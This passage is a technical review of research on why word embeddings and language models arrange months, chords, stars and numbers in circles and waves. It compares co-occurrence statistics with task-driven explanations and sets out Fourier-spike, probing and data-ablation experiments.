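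$$\hat{\mathbf f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W\,\mathbf f + \mathbf b),$$

where each column of *W* is one word's vector in the narrow layer, **b** is an adjustable offset for each word, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The twelve months formed a ring in the columns of *W* when the narrow layer had 1,000 dimensions. They also formed a ring when Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to the month entries of the raw lists, without using a network. The weekdays formed a ring in autoencoders trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

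The ring helps the network use words that occur together to reconstruct each other. When the network reconstructs "Christmas", every word in the input contributes an amount that depends on how closely its vector points in the same direction. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so the contribution from "December" usually makes the reconstruction more accurate. Earlier work on similar autoencoders had treated such contributions as noise that the network should keep small. If a passage lists all the months, their contributions nearly cancel, and the network does not wrongly output "Christmas".

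Prieto and colleagues also give a reason why training tends to produce this arrangement. Weight decay, which gradually shrinks weights during training, favours solutions with a small sum of squared weights. If the network gives each word its own direction and uses the ReLU to cut off the noise, that sum must be about one per word, or 10,000 here, compared with about one per dimension of the narrow layer, or 1,000, if related words share directions. Their experiments on real text test this mainly through clusters of related words, such as sports or first names. The clusters weakened as the narrow layer grew to 800 dimensions, and came back when the researchers added weight decay.

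The ring disappears when the autoencoder has more dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on twelve artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction. The correlations in the data were the same in every case. In the Wikipedia autoencoders, the ring of months disappeared at a smaller layer size than the ordered shape of the first ten Roman numerals did.

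This seems to contradict Karkada and colleagues, whose proof requires many dimensions, but the two kinds of model have to reproduce different things. A word embedding has to reproduce the similarities themselves, so April and June cannot become perpendicular however many dimensions there are. An autoencoder has to reproduce the individual words, and it uses the similarities only because it has too few dimensions to keep every word separate. The months can therefore have the right statistics and still not form a ring if nothing in training rewards the model for storing those statistics. Language models have far more words and concepts than dimensions, so the case with too few dimensions is probably more relevant to them.

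Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer on Wikipedia text to report, at every position, which words had appeared so far. The months formed a ring in its output weights, although the training task did not require it to calculate with months. This transformer is closer to a language model than an autoencoder is, but it was not trained to predict the next word.

### Chords and stars

If symmetry in the text determines the shape of the features, other symmetries should produce other shapes. Storan and colleagues extended the proof from shifts along a line or a cycle to any group of transformations that leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, and tested the result on music and astronomy.

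For music, Storan and colleagues used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Transposition raises every note by the same interval, turning C major into D major, for example. Inversion reflects the notes, turning major chords into minor ones. Averaging the co-occurrence table over both operations kept 82 per cent of its variation, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came near this. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles of equal size, one for the major chords and one for the minor. In the Bach embeddings, the largest pair follows the circle of fifths, in which each chord is next to those a fifth above and below it. The predicted and actual directions of the chords had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Shuffled labels gave 0.40. In ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, the similarity was 0.91, although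 the researchers chose the layer in which this structure was especially strong.

The results for stars are harder to interpret. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found in 2026 that large language models represent stars and constellations on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the leading components should be spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere what sines and cosines are to a circle. Storan and colleagues found these harmonics in roughly the predicted order in five of seven models. In the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2, the simplest harmonics matched the true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects.

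The same shape was much fainter in text. From 24 astronomy books, Storan and colleagues kept the four in which objects close together in the sky also tended to appear close together on the page. The embeddings from these four had a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. This selection favours the hypothesis. Simulations suggested that matching the language model would take 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind. In text8, which is about 130 times the size of the four books, co-occurrence had almost no relation to position in the sky, because most of the names usually refer to something else. A model trained on general text would have to pick out the astronomical uses from context before their counts could produce a sphere, and the theory does not describe that step. The model might also have learned the positions from catalogues that list coordinates.

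### Where the proof stops

Both proofs are about word embeddings. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that applying the result to a language model's activations depends on an empirical assumption.

Even for word embeddings, Karkada and colleagues have to assume more dimensions than real models have. Reproducing the whole co-occurrence table for 25,000 words can take up to 25,000 dimensions. Gemma 2 2B, the language model they compared with their theory, has 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 2,304 dimensions in its vectors. For smaller embeddings, Karkada and colleagues make a separate argument that relies on the many other words that vary with the season. The ring remains even when all counts for pairs of months are removed.

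The assumption that no eigenvalue is negative is false for Wikipedia, where about half are negative. The embedding formula takes their absolute values, so the vectors reproduce a slightly different table from the one the researchers measured. The modified table also has the symmetry, and Karkada and colleagues give a version of the proof that covers it. As a result, their predictions usually get the overall size of the shape wrong but the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves about right. Their exponential curve also doesn't fit the entries that pair a month with itself. Changing all of those entries by the same amount doesn't affect the eigenvectors or their order, but it changes the ratios between the radii.

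Getting a circle rather than an ellipse requires one more assumption. Many embedding methods, including word2vec, learn two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. The second set of vectors can undo any stretch of the first, as with the two layers of a linear network. Karkada and colleagues get a circle by assuming that the two sets start training as rotated copies of each other. With a different starting point, the same text could produce an ellipse.

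A word embedding has the same vector for "May" the month and "may" the verb. In text8 the word appears 19,115 times, about six times as often as a typical month. When Storan and colleagues kept only the uses next to numbers or other months, about 16 per cent of them, the similarity between the predicted and actual positions of the months rose from 0.90 to 0.96. Karkada and colleagues left "May" out when they calculated the principal components for their Wikipedia embeddings. A language model can use context to distinguish the month from the verb, but when Gemma 2 2B is given only the name of a month, "May" stays out of place in every layer.

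### Why a match in a large model is weaker evidence

Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, using short prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776". The plots looked much like those for the word embeddings, with a ring for the months and an open curve for the years. However, Gemma processes a year digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors, which the theory does not predict. For the states, the strongest component separated two-token names such as New York from the rest, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

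Even a perfect match would not show where Gemma's ring came from, because both accounts predict one. Gemma's training text has the co-occurrence statistics that would produce a ring, but it also includes sentences that are easier to predict by calculating with months. The word embeddings and the autoencoders did not have to do such calculations, so a ring in them counts against the claim that a ring requires calculation.

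A second experiment by Prieto and colleagues shows that a task can produce a map too. They gave a small network pairs of US cities and trained it to name the compass direction from one to the other. The training data contained no text, and the pairs carried no information about which cities belong together, since each pair appeared only once. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe explained 98 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of cities that were not used to train the probe. The network also used the map. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 22 per cent when the researchers removed the coordinate directions, but only to 93 per cent when they removed everything else. Finding a map inside a language model therefore does not show whether word statistics or a calculation produced it.

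Irregularities are more informative than the ideal shape because the two accounts make different predictions about them. The kinks at the world wars come from what people write about, and they would not help a model that only had to count years. Karkada and colleagues show these kinks in word embeddings. Finding them at the same dates in a large model would be better evidence of where the feature comes from than finding another smooth curve. The misplaced "May" in Gemma is a smaller example, since it resembles the distortion in the Wikipedia embeddings and adding months would be easier without it.

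## Why a periodic pattern in embeddings may be unreadable

Each month has one name, so a circle of months needs only twelve points in the right order. A circle of last digits must also group numbers together. A hundred of the numbers from 0 to 999 end in 7, and all hundred must lie near the same point on the circle. The usual evidence for such circles is a set of peaks in the frequency spectrum, like those at periods 2, 5 and 10 that Kantamneni and Tegmark used to build their helix. Fu and colleagues showed that these peaks can appear even when the numbers ending in 7 are scattered among all the others. They therefore distinguish a Fourier spike, which is a peak at some period *T*, from a readable residue, which is a remainder after division by *T* that a linear classifier can recover from the embedding.

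### What a spike measures

Fu and colleagues used a tokenizer that gives each of the *N* = 1,000 numbers from 0 to 999 its own token. Write $e(n)$ for the embedding of the number *n*. For a wave that completes ν cycles per number, they computed

$$F_\nu = \sum_{n}\big(\cos 2\pi\nu n - i\,\sin 2\pi\nu n\big)\,\frac{e(n)}{\sqrt N}.$$

Here *n* runs over all the numbers, and *i* is the square root of −1. The sum is large only if the embeddings rise and fall in step with the wave. Its squared length, $\|F_\nu\|^2$, is the power at that frequency. If the embeddings encode the last digit, the power should peak at ν = 0.1, well above its level at neighbouring frequencies such as 0.099 and 0.101.

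A pattern that repeats every ten numbers need not be a smooth wave, and any departure from smoothness adds power at 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9. The total power at period *T* includes all of these:

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}\|F_{\ell/T}\|^2.$$

To relate this to what a classifier can do, sort the numbers into *T* classes by residue. For *T* = 10, one class contains 7, 17, 27 and so on up to 997. Let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of class $C_r$, and μ the average of all the embeddings. Two matrices then describe how the numbers are spread out:

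$$S_B=\frac1T\sum_{r}(\mu_r-\mu)(\mu_r-\mu)^\top,\qquad S_W=\frac1N\sum_{r}\sum_{n\in C_r}(e(n)-\mu_r)(e(n)-\mu_r)^\top.$$

The between-class scatter $S_B$ measures how far apart the class averages are. The within-class scatter $S_W$ measures how far the numbers lie from the average of their own class. The trace of each matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, gives the total spread over all directions. When *T* divides *N*, the two traces follow directly from the spectrum:

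$$\mathrm{Tr}(S_B)=\frac{\Phi_T}{N},\qquad \mathrm{Tr}(S_W)=\frac1N\sum_{\text{all other }\nu\neq 0}\|F_\nu\|^2.$$

(Fu and colleagues prove this in an appendix, but a remark in their main text puts the *N* on the wrong side of the first equation.) The power at period *T* therefore measures the spread of the class averages, and the remaining power measures the spread within classes. The spectrum does not show whether the two kinds of spread lie in the same directions.

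### Necessary but not sufficient

Fu and colleagues prove that if $\Phi_T$ is zero, no linear probe can recover *n* mod *T* better than chance. They also prove that however large $\Phi_T$ is, there are embeddings with at least that much power for which every linear classifier performs arbitrarily close to chance.

The first part follows from the identity, because without power at period *T* all the class averages coincide. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues had already proved a more exact version in *LEACE* (2023). They showed that the class averages are equal if and only if no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on any convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises. A threshold set by hand can still do better than guessing. Suppose the numbers 0, 2 and 4 have the one-dimensional embeddings −1, −1 and 2, while 1, 3 and 5 have 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average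 zero, so logistic regression learns nothing, yet the rule "negative means even" is right for four of the six numbers. This exception matters little in practice because the probes in this work are logistic regressions.

For the second part, Fu and colleagues construct an embedding that is a single number:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T\rfloor.$$

The first term encodes the residue, and the second counts how many complete blocks of *T* numbers come before *n*. If *T* = 5, *N* = 25, *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.1, the numbers with residue 0 lie between 0 and 0.4, those with residue 1 lie between 1 and 1.4, and so on, so four thresholds separate the five classes perfectly.

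If *B* is 10, the numbers 0 to 4 lie at positions 0 to 4, the numbers 5 to 9 at positions 10 to 14, and the residues now run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 along the line five times over. A linear classifier can only cut a line into at most five stretches and give each stretch one label. Every complete run of residues inside a stretch contains one number that fits the label, and each of the four cuts can add at most one more. At most 5 + 4 = 9 of the 25 numbers can be right, or 36 per cent, where guessing would get 20. In general

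$$\text{accuracy}\;\le\;\frac1T+\frac{T-1}{N},$$

which is 10.9 per cent for *T* = 10 and *N* = 1,000, against 10 per cent for guessing.

Raising *B* does not change the power at period *T*, because every class contains one number from each block, so the second term shifts all the class averages equally. In the example with 25 numbers, the between-class scatter is 2 and $\Phi_5$ is 50 for both values of *B*, but the within-class scatter rises from 0.02 to 200.

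Constant power does not guarantee a visible spike, however. The power at neighbouring frequencies grows with $B^2$, so the peak is roughly $(TA/B)^2$ times as high as its surroundings. When *B* = *TA*, the formula reduces to $e(n)=An$, the ordinary number line, which has no peak at all. The proof requires *B* to be greater than (*T* − 1)*A*, and in that range the peak is faint at best. A smaller *B* makes the point better, as these three cases with *T* = 10, *N* = 1,000 and *A* = 5 show:

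| *B* | Peak at period 10 relative to its neighbours | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | about 2.8 million times as high | 100% |
| 1 | 2,500 times as high | 14.5% |
| 50 | no peak | 10.9% |

With *B* = 1, the numbers ending in 0 occupy positions 0 to 99, those ending in 1 occupy 5 to 104, and those ending in 9 occupy 45 to 144. A classifier can label at most one number correctly at each of the 145 positions, so it gets at most 145 of the 1,000 numbers right. A spike can therefore be very large while the last digit remains almost unreadable.

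The construction works because both of its terms lie on the same axis. If they lay on independent axes, as Fu and colleagues describe them on their website, a classifier could use the first axis, ignore the second and recover every residue. In an embedding with many dimensions, the outcome depends on how much numbers of the same class vary in the directions that carry the periodic signal. Fu and colleagues measure this with Fisher's discriminant, the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any single direction. Even if the smallest within-class variance in any direction is known, the power at period *T* determines this ratio only to within a factor of (*T* − 1) times the condition number of $S_W$, which is the largest within-class variance in any direction divided by the smallest.

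### The same text in different networks

Fu and colleagues looked for this gap in real networks by training several designs, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They trained each probe on nine tenths of the numbers and tested it on the rest. Held-out numbers matter here because the embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, and in that many dimensions a linear classifier can usually sort 900 points into any classes whatsoever. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa,

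$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 100 per cent for a perfect probe, whatever the number of classes.

The probe reached a kappa of 96 on the transformer for telling odd numbers from even ones and 85 for the last digit, which means that it got about 87 per cent of last digits right. On Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward, it reached 95 and 78. On the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design from 1997, it stayed at chance for every residue that Fu and colleagues tested. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its Fisher ratio was about a hundred times smaller.

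The condition number of the LSTM's within-class scatter was 8,569, so for *T* = 10 the two bounds on the Fisher ratio are about 77,000 times apart. With bounds that far apart, a probe can fail but does not have to. The theorem also does not strictly cover the LSTM, because it limits classifiers that have access to every number, and the LSTM's probe failed on numbers it had not seen. The theorem establishes that a spike does not guarantee a readable pattern, and the LSTM is evidence that trained networks, as well as constructed ones, can have one without the other.

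The LSTM was also smaller than the transformer, with 101 million parameters outside the embeddings against 189 million. Size is probably not the reason it failed, because cutting it from twelve layers to four did not change how well its probes performed. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer, the kappa rose to 85 for odd and even and 39 for the last digit, and the condition number fell to 1,048. Residual connections may help because they give the training signal a more direct path back to the embeddings, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

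The choice of optimizer had a smaller effect, and which optimizer did better depended on the network. Fu and colleagues compared AdamW, a standard choice for language models, with Muon, a method from 2024. For the last digit, the transformer had a kappa of 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with AdamW, and Gated DeltaNet had 77.8 with Muon and 69.7 with AdamW. Mamba-2, another recurrent network, did slightly better with AdamW, at 80.1 against 76.7. The spectra were nearly identical throughout, so nobody could have predicted these differences from the spikes.

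### Spikes from counting alone

Fu and colleagues also computed a spectrum without training a model. They replaced each number's embedding with a single value, how often that number appears in the training text, and found the same spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

The reason is that people prefer round numbers. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) analyses more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, a collection of British speech and writing from the late twentieth century. The number 100 appeared 14,819 times, 99 appeared 881 times and 101 appeared 429 times. In the paper's statistical model, which controlled for a number's size and other kinds of roundness, being a multiple of ten raised the expected frequency about twelvefold. Being a multiple of five made almost no further difference.

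A preference for multiples of ten is enough to produce all three spikes. In a list with a 1 at every multiple of ten and a 0 everywhere else, waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2 all have the same power, because they complete exactly one, two and five cycles between one multiple of ten and the next. Waves with periods of 3⅓ and 2½ also fit a whole number of cycles and have the same power. A spike at period 2 therefore doesn't require anyone to treat odd and even numbers differently in general.

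The same frequencies are almost useless for reading a number's last digit. The number 3 appeared 98,035 times in the British corpus, far more often than 100, because small numbers are common whether or not they are round. No frequency cut-off can therefore pick out the multiples of ten, and the frequency of 347 does not distinguish it from 346 or 348. Probes on the frequencies performed at chance for every residue.

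A network can easily pick up these frequencies. Fu and colleagues' models also use the embeddings to score output tokens, so a model can give common tokens the higher average scores they need by moving their vectors along a shared direction. If it does, position along that direction will have the same spikes as the frequencies. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw token frequencies, and Fu and colleagues suggest that its number embeddings contain little beyond token frequency.

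### Consequences for the two accounts

A spike at period 10 is poor evidence that a model learned last digits in order to calculate. It is also weak support for Karkada and colleagues' version of the statistical account, which depends on pairs of words appearing together, because counts of single words are enough to produce the spikes. The spikes appear even in a transformer trained on text whose numbers are drawn at random with their original frequencies. Kantamneni and Tegmark's claim about addition is much more secure than claims that rest only on a spectrum, because they also changed the helix inside the models and saw the answers change.

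Readable residues are harder to explain. The transformer and the LSTM were trained on the same text and the same task, predicting the next token, but only the transformer's embeddings had readable residues. So neither the text nor the task is enough to determine the geometry. The task account could still hold if the transformer learned calculations that use last digits and the LSTM didn't. The comparison doesn't rule this out, but it covered only the embeddings, so it provides no direct evidence of such calculations.

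Results from two simpler methods suggest that a later calculation is not always necessary. Fu and colleagues trained word2vec on the same text and also built embeddings from a table of co-occurrence scores similar to the one Karkada and colleagues used. Neither method has later layers, but their embeddings reached kappas of 29.3 and 27.1 for the last digit, well above the LSTM's and well below the transformer's. Pairs of words therefore contain some usable information about last digits, and the transformer extracts more, either from longer stretches of text or from calculations it learns.

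In the larger models they probed, Fu and colleagues could read remainders that a preference for round numbers cannot explain. In eight published models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, the kappa for the last digit was at least 99.4. For the remainder after division by 3, GPT-2 was at chance, while Llama-3-8B reached 99.8. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, reached 84.4 for division by 7 and 92.0 for division by 9. Writers of English have no general preference for multiples of 7, so these remainders must come from more than how often each number appears. The models differ in training data as well as size, and we cannot tell from the probes whether the remainders came from word associations or arithmetic.

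Months and weekdays avoid this problem, at least in their embeddings. With twelve month names and a period of 12, each class contains one name, so there is no within-class scatter to hide the pattern. Fu and colleagues propose checking whether these words can also have spikes without a readable pattern, but that could happen only in activations, where the same month has different vectors in different sentences.

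### Readable residues without a circle

A linear classifier can identify the last digit perfectly even if the digits don't lie on a circle. A linear classifier for *T* classes can use up to *T* − 1 dimensions, which is nine for last digits, while a circle needs only two. Suppose all numbers ending in 0 share one vector, all numbers ending in 1 share another, and so on, with the ten vectors equal in length and perpendicular to each other. The classifier would make no mistakes, but 3 would be as far from 4 as from 8, so the vectors wouldn't put the digits in any order.

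The model also does not need a wave with a period of 10 to encode a number's last digit. One coordinate could separate odd numbers from even ones, and two more could place the numbers on a circle with a period of 5. The ten last digits would then lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism. For example, a number that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 must end in 7. A linear classifier can pick out each corner, even though the power at ν = 0.1 would be zero.

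Fu and colleagues devised a stricter test, a circular probe that maps each embedding to a point on a circle and chooses the nearest of ten evenly spaced directions. They report results from it only for models trained on addition. The probe can succeed even when the model has no circle, because a linear map can send ten perpendicular vectors to any ten points in a plane, including ten points in order around a circle. Researchers therefore also need the spectrum to establish a circle. Nearly all of $\Phi_{10}$ lies at ν = 0.1 and its mirror image at 0.9 for a true period-10 circle, whereas it is spread evenly over all nine frequencies for ten perpendicular vectors.

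Better evidence of regular waves in models trained on text comes from probes that identify the number itself. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes a probe that matches a learned projection of the embedding to a fixed set of sines and cosines. It can identify numbers it was not trained on, which would be impossible if the vectors were arranged arbitrarily. The probe recovered the exact integer with very high accuracy in every model except OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings also showed little of the usual wave pattern. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) notes that this probe does not require a strictly sinusoidal structure, and fits a more constrained version to every layer of six models from three families. Both sinusoidal probes were more accurate than the alternatives, which suggests that the waves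 continue beyond the embeddings. Because the probes combine waves of many periods, their success is better evidence for a set of circles, like those in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, than for a single circle of last digits.

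## What remains when the statistics are removed or scrambled

If word statistics produce the ring of months and the readable last digits, a model trained without those statistics should have neither. Karkada and colleagues erased the entries for pairs of months from a table of word co-occurrence and recalculated the embeddings. Fu and colleagues altered or hid the relations among numbers in a language model's training data and retrained the model from scratch. What survived depended heavily on which other statistics each change left in place.

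### Erasing the pairs of months

Karkada and colleagues took their Wikipedia table of 25,000 words and set the 144 entries for pairs of months to zero, the score expected by chance. In the altered table, April was no more closely related to May than to October. They then calculated 1,000-dimensional embeddings using the same method as before.

The months still formed a ring in calendar order. (The researchers again left out "May" when calculating the principal components.) The inner products between the month vectors were close to the original values of the entries the researchers had erased.

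The paper's abstract describes the change as "removing all sentences in which two months co-occur", but the experiment changed only the table. Deleting the sentences would remove other co-occurrences as well. Without "The slopes are open from December to April", for example, the table would also lose an appearance of "slopes" near "December". In a 2020 study of analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos deleted every sentence containing both words of a pair, and their embeddings still completed the analogies accurately. The ring of months might also survive such a deletion, but the experiment on the table does not test that.

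### How other words bring the ring back

The word "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often near "August". These associations are not among the 144 erased entries, and they are enough to put the months in order.

A smaller table shows how this works. Take the four seasons and the words "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest". Give each word a score of 1 with its own season, −1 with the opposite season and 0 with the other two. Score the four words with each other in the same way, so that "ski" has 1 with itself and −1 with "beach". Finally, set all sixteen scores between seasons to 0. The largest eigenvalue of this table is 3.24, and two patterns share it:

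| Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Ski | Blossom | Beach | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.62 | 0 | −1.62 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.62 | 0 | −1.62 |

Multiplying the upper pattern by the winter row gives 1.62 + 1.62 = 3.24, all of it from "ski" and "beach". An embedding that keeps only these two patterns puts winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the table contains no information about how any season relates to another. "Ski" lies in the same direction as winter, but further out.

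This embedding doesn't reproduce the table exactly, since the inner product of winter and summer is −0.45 instead of 0. Two further patterns, with an eigenvalue of −1.24, would supply the missing +0.45, but a compressed embedding drops them because their eigenvalue is smaller. This is why Karkada and colleagues stress that they used far fewer dimensions than words. Their main proof, in which a large enough embedding reproduces every entry, does not apply here because a table with an erased block like this one must have negative eigenvalues. The embedding formula uses the eigenvalues' absolute values, so the ring in the seasons example would survive even if the embedding kept all four patterns.

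The full table has far more seasonal words, so erasing the months' entries matters even less. By the definition of an eigenvector, a month's value in a pattern φ with eigenvalue λ is

$$\phi(i) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j M^\star_{ij}\,\phi(j),$$

a weighted sum over every word *j* in the vocabulary. The experiment removes twelve terms from the sum for each month. If twelve hundred seasonal words were spread evenly through the year, those twelve terms would supply about one hundredth of it. The ring would shrink by about one per cent and keep its shape. If the months were the only seasonal words, the sum would be zero and the ring would vanish. Karkada and colleagues make the argument in general terms. The large eigenvalues, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the size of the disturbance stays fixed.

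### Season as a hidden variable

The argument needs many words to follow the same yearly rhythm. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a latent variable, a quantity that affects the text without appearing in the table. Here it is the time of year, *t*. Each seasonal word has a date $t_i$ at which it is most common, and its frequency at other times is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big[1 + g(t - t_i)\big],$$

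where *g* is highest at zero, falls off equally on both sides and averages zero over the year. They assume that seasonal words appear independently of one another at any given time of year. Averaging over a year of length *T* then gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\Big[1 + \frac1T\int g(u)\,g(u + t_i - t_j)\,du\Big].$$

Suppose the frequencies of "ski" and "snow" each follow a cosine over the year, peaking in mid-January at 80 per cent above average and falling to 80 per cent below average in mid-July. The two words will appear together 1.32 times as often as expected by chance. If "beach" varies by the same amount but peaks in mid-July, "ski" and "beach" will appear together 0.68 times as often as expected by chance.

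The integral depends only on how far apart two words are in the year, so the model produces the translation symmetry that the earlier proof had to assume. This symmetry applies to a large family of seasonal words, which includes "ski" and "snow" as well as the twelve months.

Real seasonal words may not be spread evenly through the year, and "Christmas" and "tree" appear together for reasons other than their shared association with December. Karkada and colleagues partly address this with a second model, in which words also have yes-or-no attributes such as singular or plural. If the attributes affect co-occurrence independently of the season, the seasonal and attribute patterns are separate eigenvectors, and the circle remains.

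### Which words are enough

Karkada and colleagues also tested how few other words were needed to recover the circle of months. They built a table from only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, again with zeros for every pair of months. The months still formed a circle, this time with "May" included in the calculation. With the hundred most seasonal words, the reconstruction was very good. The error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of added words, and it fell more slowly when they chose those words at random from the vocabulary.

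A control experiment used the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which are not tied to seasons, and the months came out in the wrong order. This rules out the possibility that the method arranges any twelve words in a circle when given enough other words.

The way Karkada and colleagues chose the helper words makes the successful cases less surprising. To find the hundred most seasonal words, they compared every word's embedding with those of the twelve months and kept the words whose similarity to the months rose and fell most strongly in calendar order. Words selected this way are bound to help with the order of the months. The experiment with the full vocabulary avoids this weakness because it involved no selection.

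Prieto and colleagues found the same link between months and other words in their autoencoder, where the vectors for "Christmas" and "summer" line up with the months that those words accompany. They suggest using such alignments to distinguish structure that reflects which words occur together from structure that forms because a calculation requires a numerical value, such as an angle. If a network arranged the months in a ring only to add them, the addition would not require "Christmas" to be next to December. Finding "Christmas" there in a large model would show that word statistics had shaped the ring, though the model might still use the ring to calculate.

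### The season is still in the table

The experiment removed only one of the ways in which the table encodes the calendar. It left about 300,000 entries linking the twelve months to the other 24,988 words, and those entries also contain seasonal information. The ring's survival therefore shows that many parts of the table encode the same calendar, not that the shape is independent of word statistics.

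The result does answer the objection that some of the regularity among the months could be left over from calculations by human writers. Erasing the month pairs removes the direct trace of those calculations, and the ring still appears. Words like "ski" appear near "December" for reasons that have little to do with adding months.

No language model was involved, however, and a transformer could depend more heavily than a word embedding on the months appearing together. Adler and colleagues point out that derivations of geometry from word counts usually concern simple models, and that they explain a fixed arrangement but not how a network's layers transform it. They also found that the average attention between tokens in real models correlates strongly with co-occurrence. This is a reason to expect a transformer to pick up the same redundant signals, but it doesn't replace running the experiment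 on one.

### Changing what a model can learn about numbers

Fu and colleagues did train language models to study numbers. They kept the transformer, the optimizer (Muon) and the 10 billion tokens of web text from their main experiment, and changed either the numbers in the text or how much text the model could see at once. One sentence can illustrate all the conditions: "The train left platform 9 an hour late with 45 passengers and reached Leeds after 20 minutes."

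- **Redrawn numbers.** They replaced every number token with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers, so the sentence might contain 2, 100 and 1.
- **Swapped numbers.** They kept the words in place and filled the number slots with a run of consecutive numbers taken from other documents. The sentence might contain 12, 13 and 14. Numbers still follow one another in a natural order, but they have nothing to do with the text.
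- **Limited numbers.** They left the text unchanged and blocked attention between parts of it, so that the model could see at most one, two or eight number tokens together. With a limit of one, the model would process "The train left platform 9 an hour", "late with 45 passengers and" and "reached Leeds after 20 minutes" as separate texts.
- **Short windows.** They cut the text into separate windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens. The original model could see 1,024.

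The table below shows the results for the last digit, with each kappa converted into the share of numbers the probe classified correctly. It includes the two simpler methods, word2vec and embeddings calculated from positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), a co-occurrence score with negative values set to zero.

| Condition | Kappa | Last digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 | 87% |
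| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 | 79% |
| Window of 64 tokens | 72.0 | 75% |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 | 58% |
| Window of 8 tokens | 51.7 | 57% |
| Window of 4 tokens | 47.4 | 53% |
| Only 1 number visible | 45.0 | 51% |
| Window of 2 tokens | 40.6 | 47% |
| word2vec | 29.3 | 36% |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 | 36% |
| PPMI | 27.1 | 34% |
| Numbers redrawn at random | chance | 10% |

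The Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 survived in every condition.

A last digit can be readable without lying on a circle, and the original model's results are a reason not to assume that it does. The model's kappa was 85.4 for last digits but only 63.5 for remainders after division by 5, even though the last digit determines that remainder. A linear classifier for these remainders has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7 into one class, and it evidently does this less reliably. On a clean circle of period 5, those numbers would lie at the same point.

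### What pairs of neighbouring tokens can teach

The result with a two-token window is the best evidence in this set for the statistical account. A model trained with this window can only predict the second token from the first, so all it can learn about context is how often each token follows another. It cannot add two numbers and check the result, because the result does not fit in the window. The probe still read nearly half of the last digits correctly.

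In English ordinals, a neighbouring token can reveal a number's last digit. The ending "st" follows 21, 31 and 41, "nd" follows 22 and 32, and "rd" follows 23 and 33. A model that has to predict these endings benefits if its representations of all the numbers that take "st" share a feature. Other cues, such as the words that tend to come before or after round numbers, are probably weaker.

The windows also reduce the amount of training. Only one token in a two-token window has another token before it, compared with three in a window of four and seven in a window of eight. With two-token windows, the model therefore learns from only half of the adjacent pairs in the text, and some of the rise from 40.6 to 51.7 may come from training on more predictions.

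With one visible number, the model can use much more text but still cannot add two numerals, so the kappa of 45.0 must come from the words around the number. The limit applies only to numerals and would not exclude a sentence like "twelve plus nine is 21", but such sentences are probably too rare to affect the result much.

Fu and colleagues note that this model outperforms word2vec and PPMI, and suggest that predicting the next token extracts more information about numbers than the older methods do. Longer context cannot be the whole reason, because the model with a two-token window also outperforms them. Unlike standard word2vec, that model has to learn which token comes first, which helps with a cue like "21st". Its optimizer is also different, and the choice between Muon and AdamW alone changed the original transformer's kappa by 13 points.

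### Seeing several numbers together

Allowing two numbers together raised the kappa from 45.0 to 53.0, and allowing eight raised it to 77.2. This part of the experiment could support the task account, because a model given several numbers can relate them by arithmetic. It might learn that the items on a bill add up to the total, or that someone born in 1950 turned 30 in 1980.

The gain could equally come from richer co-occurrence among numbers. Writers who give a range tend to choose two round numbers, as in "between 20 and 30", so one number helps predict the last digit of the next. A model can learn this without doing any addition. The experiment varies both possible causes at once, so it can't separate their effects.

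It also changes the amount of text, because a segment with eight numbers contains the words around all eight and is usually much longer than a segment with one. Longer windows go with more readable digits, but they also contain more numbers. Neither series varies how many numbers appear while keeping the amount of text fixed.

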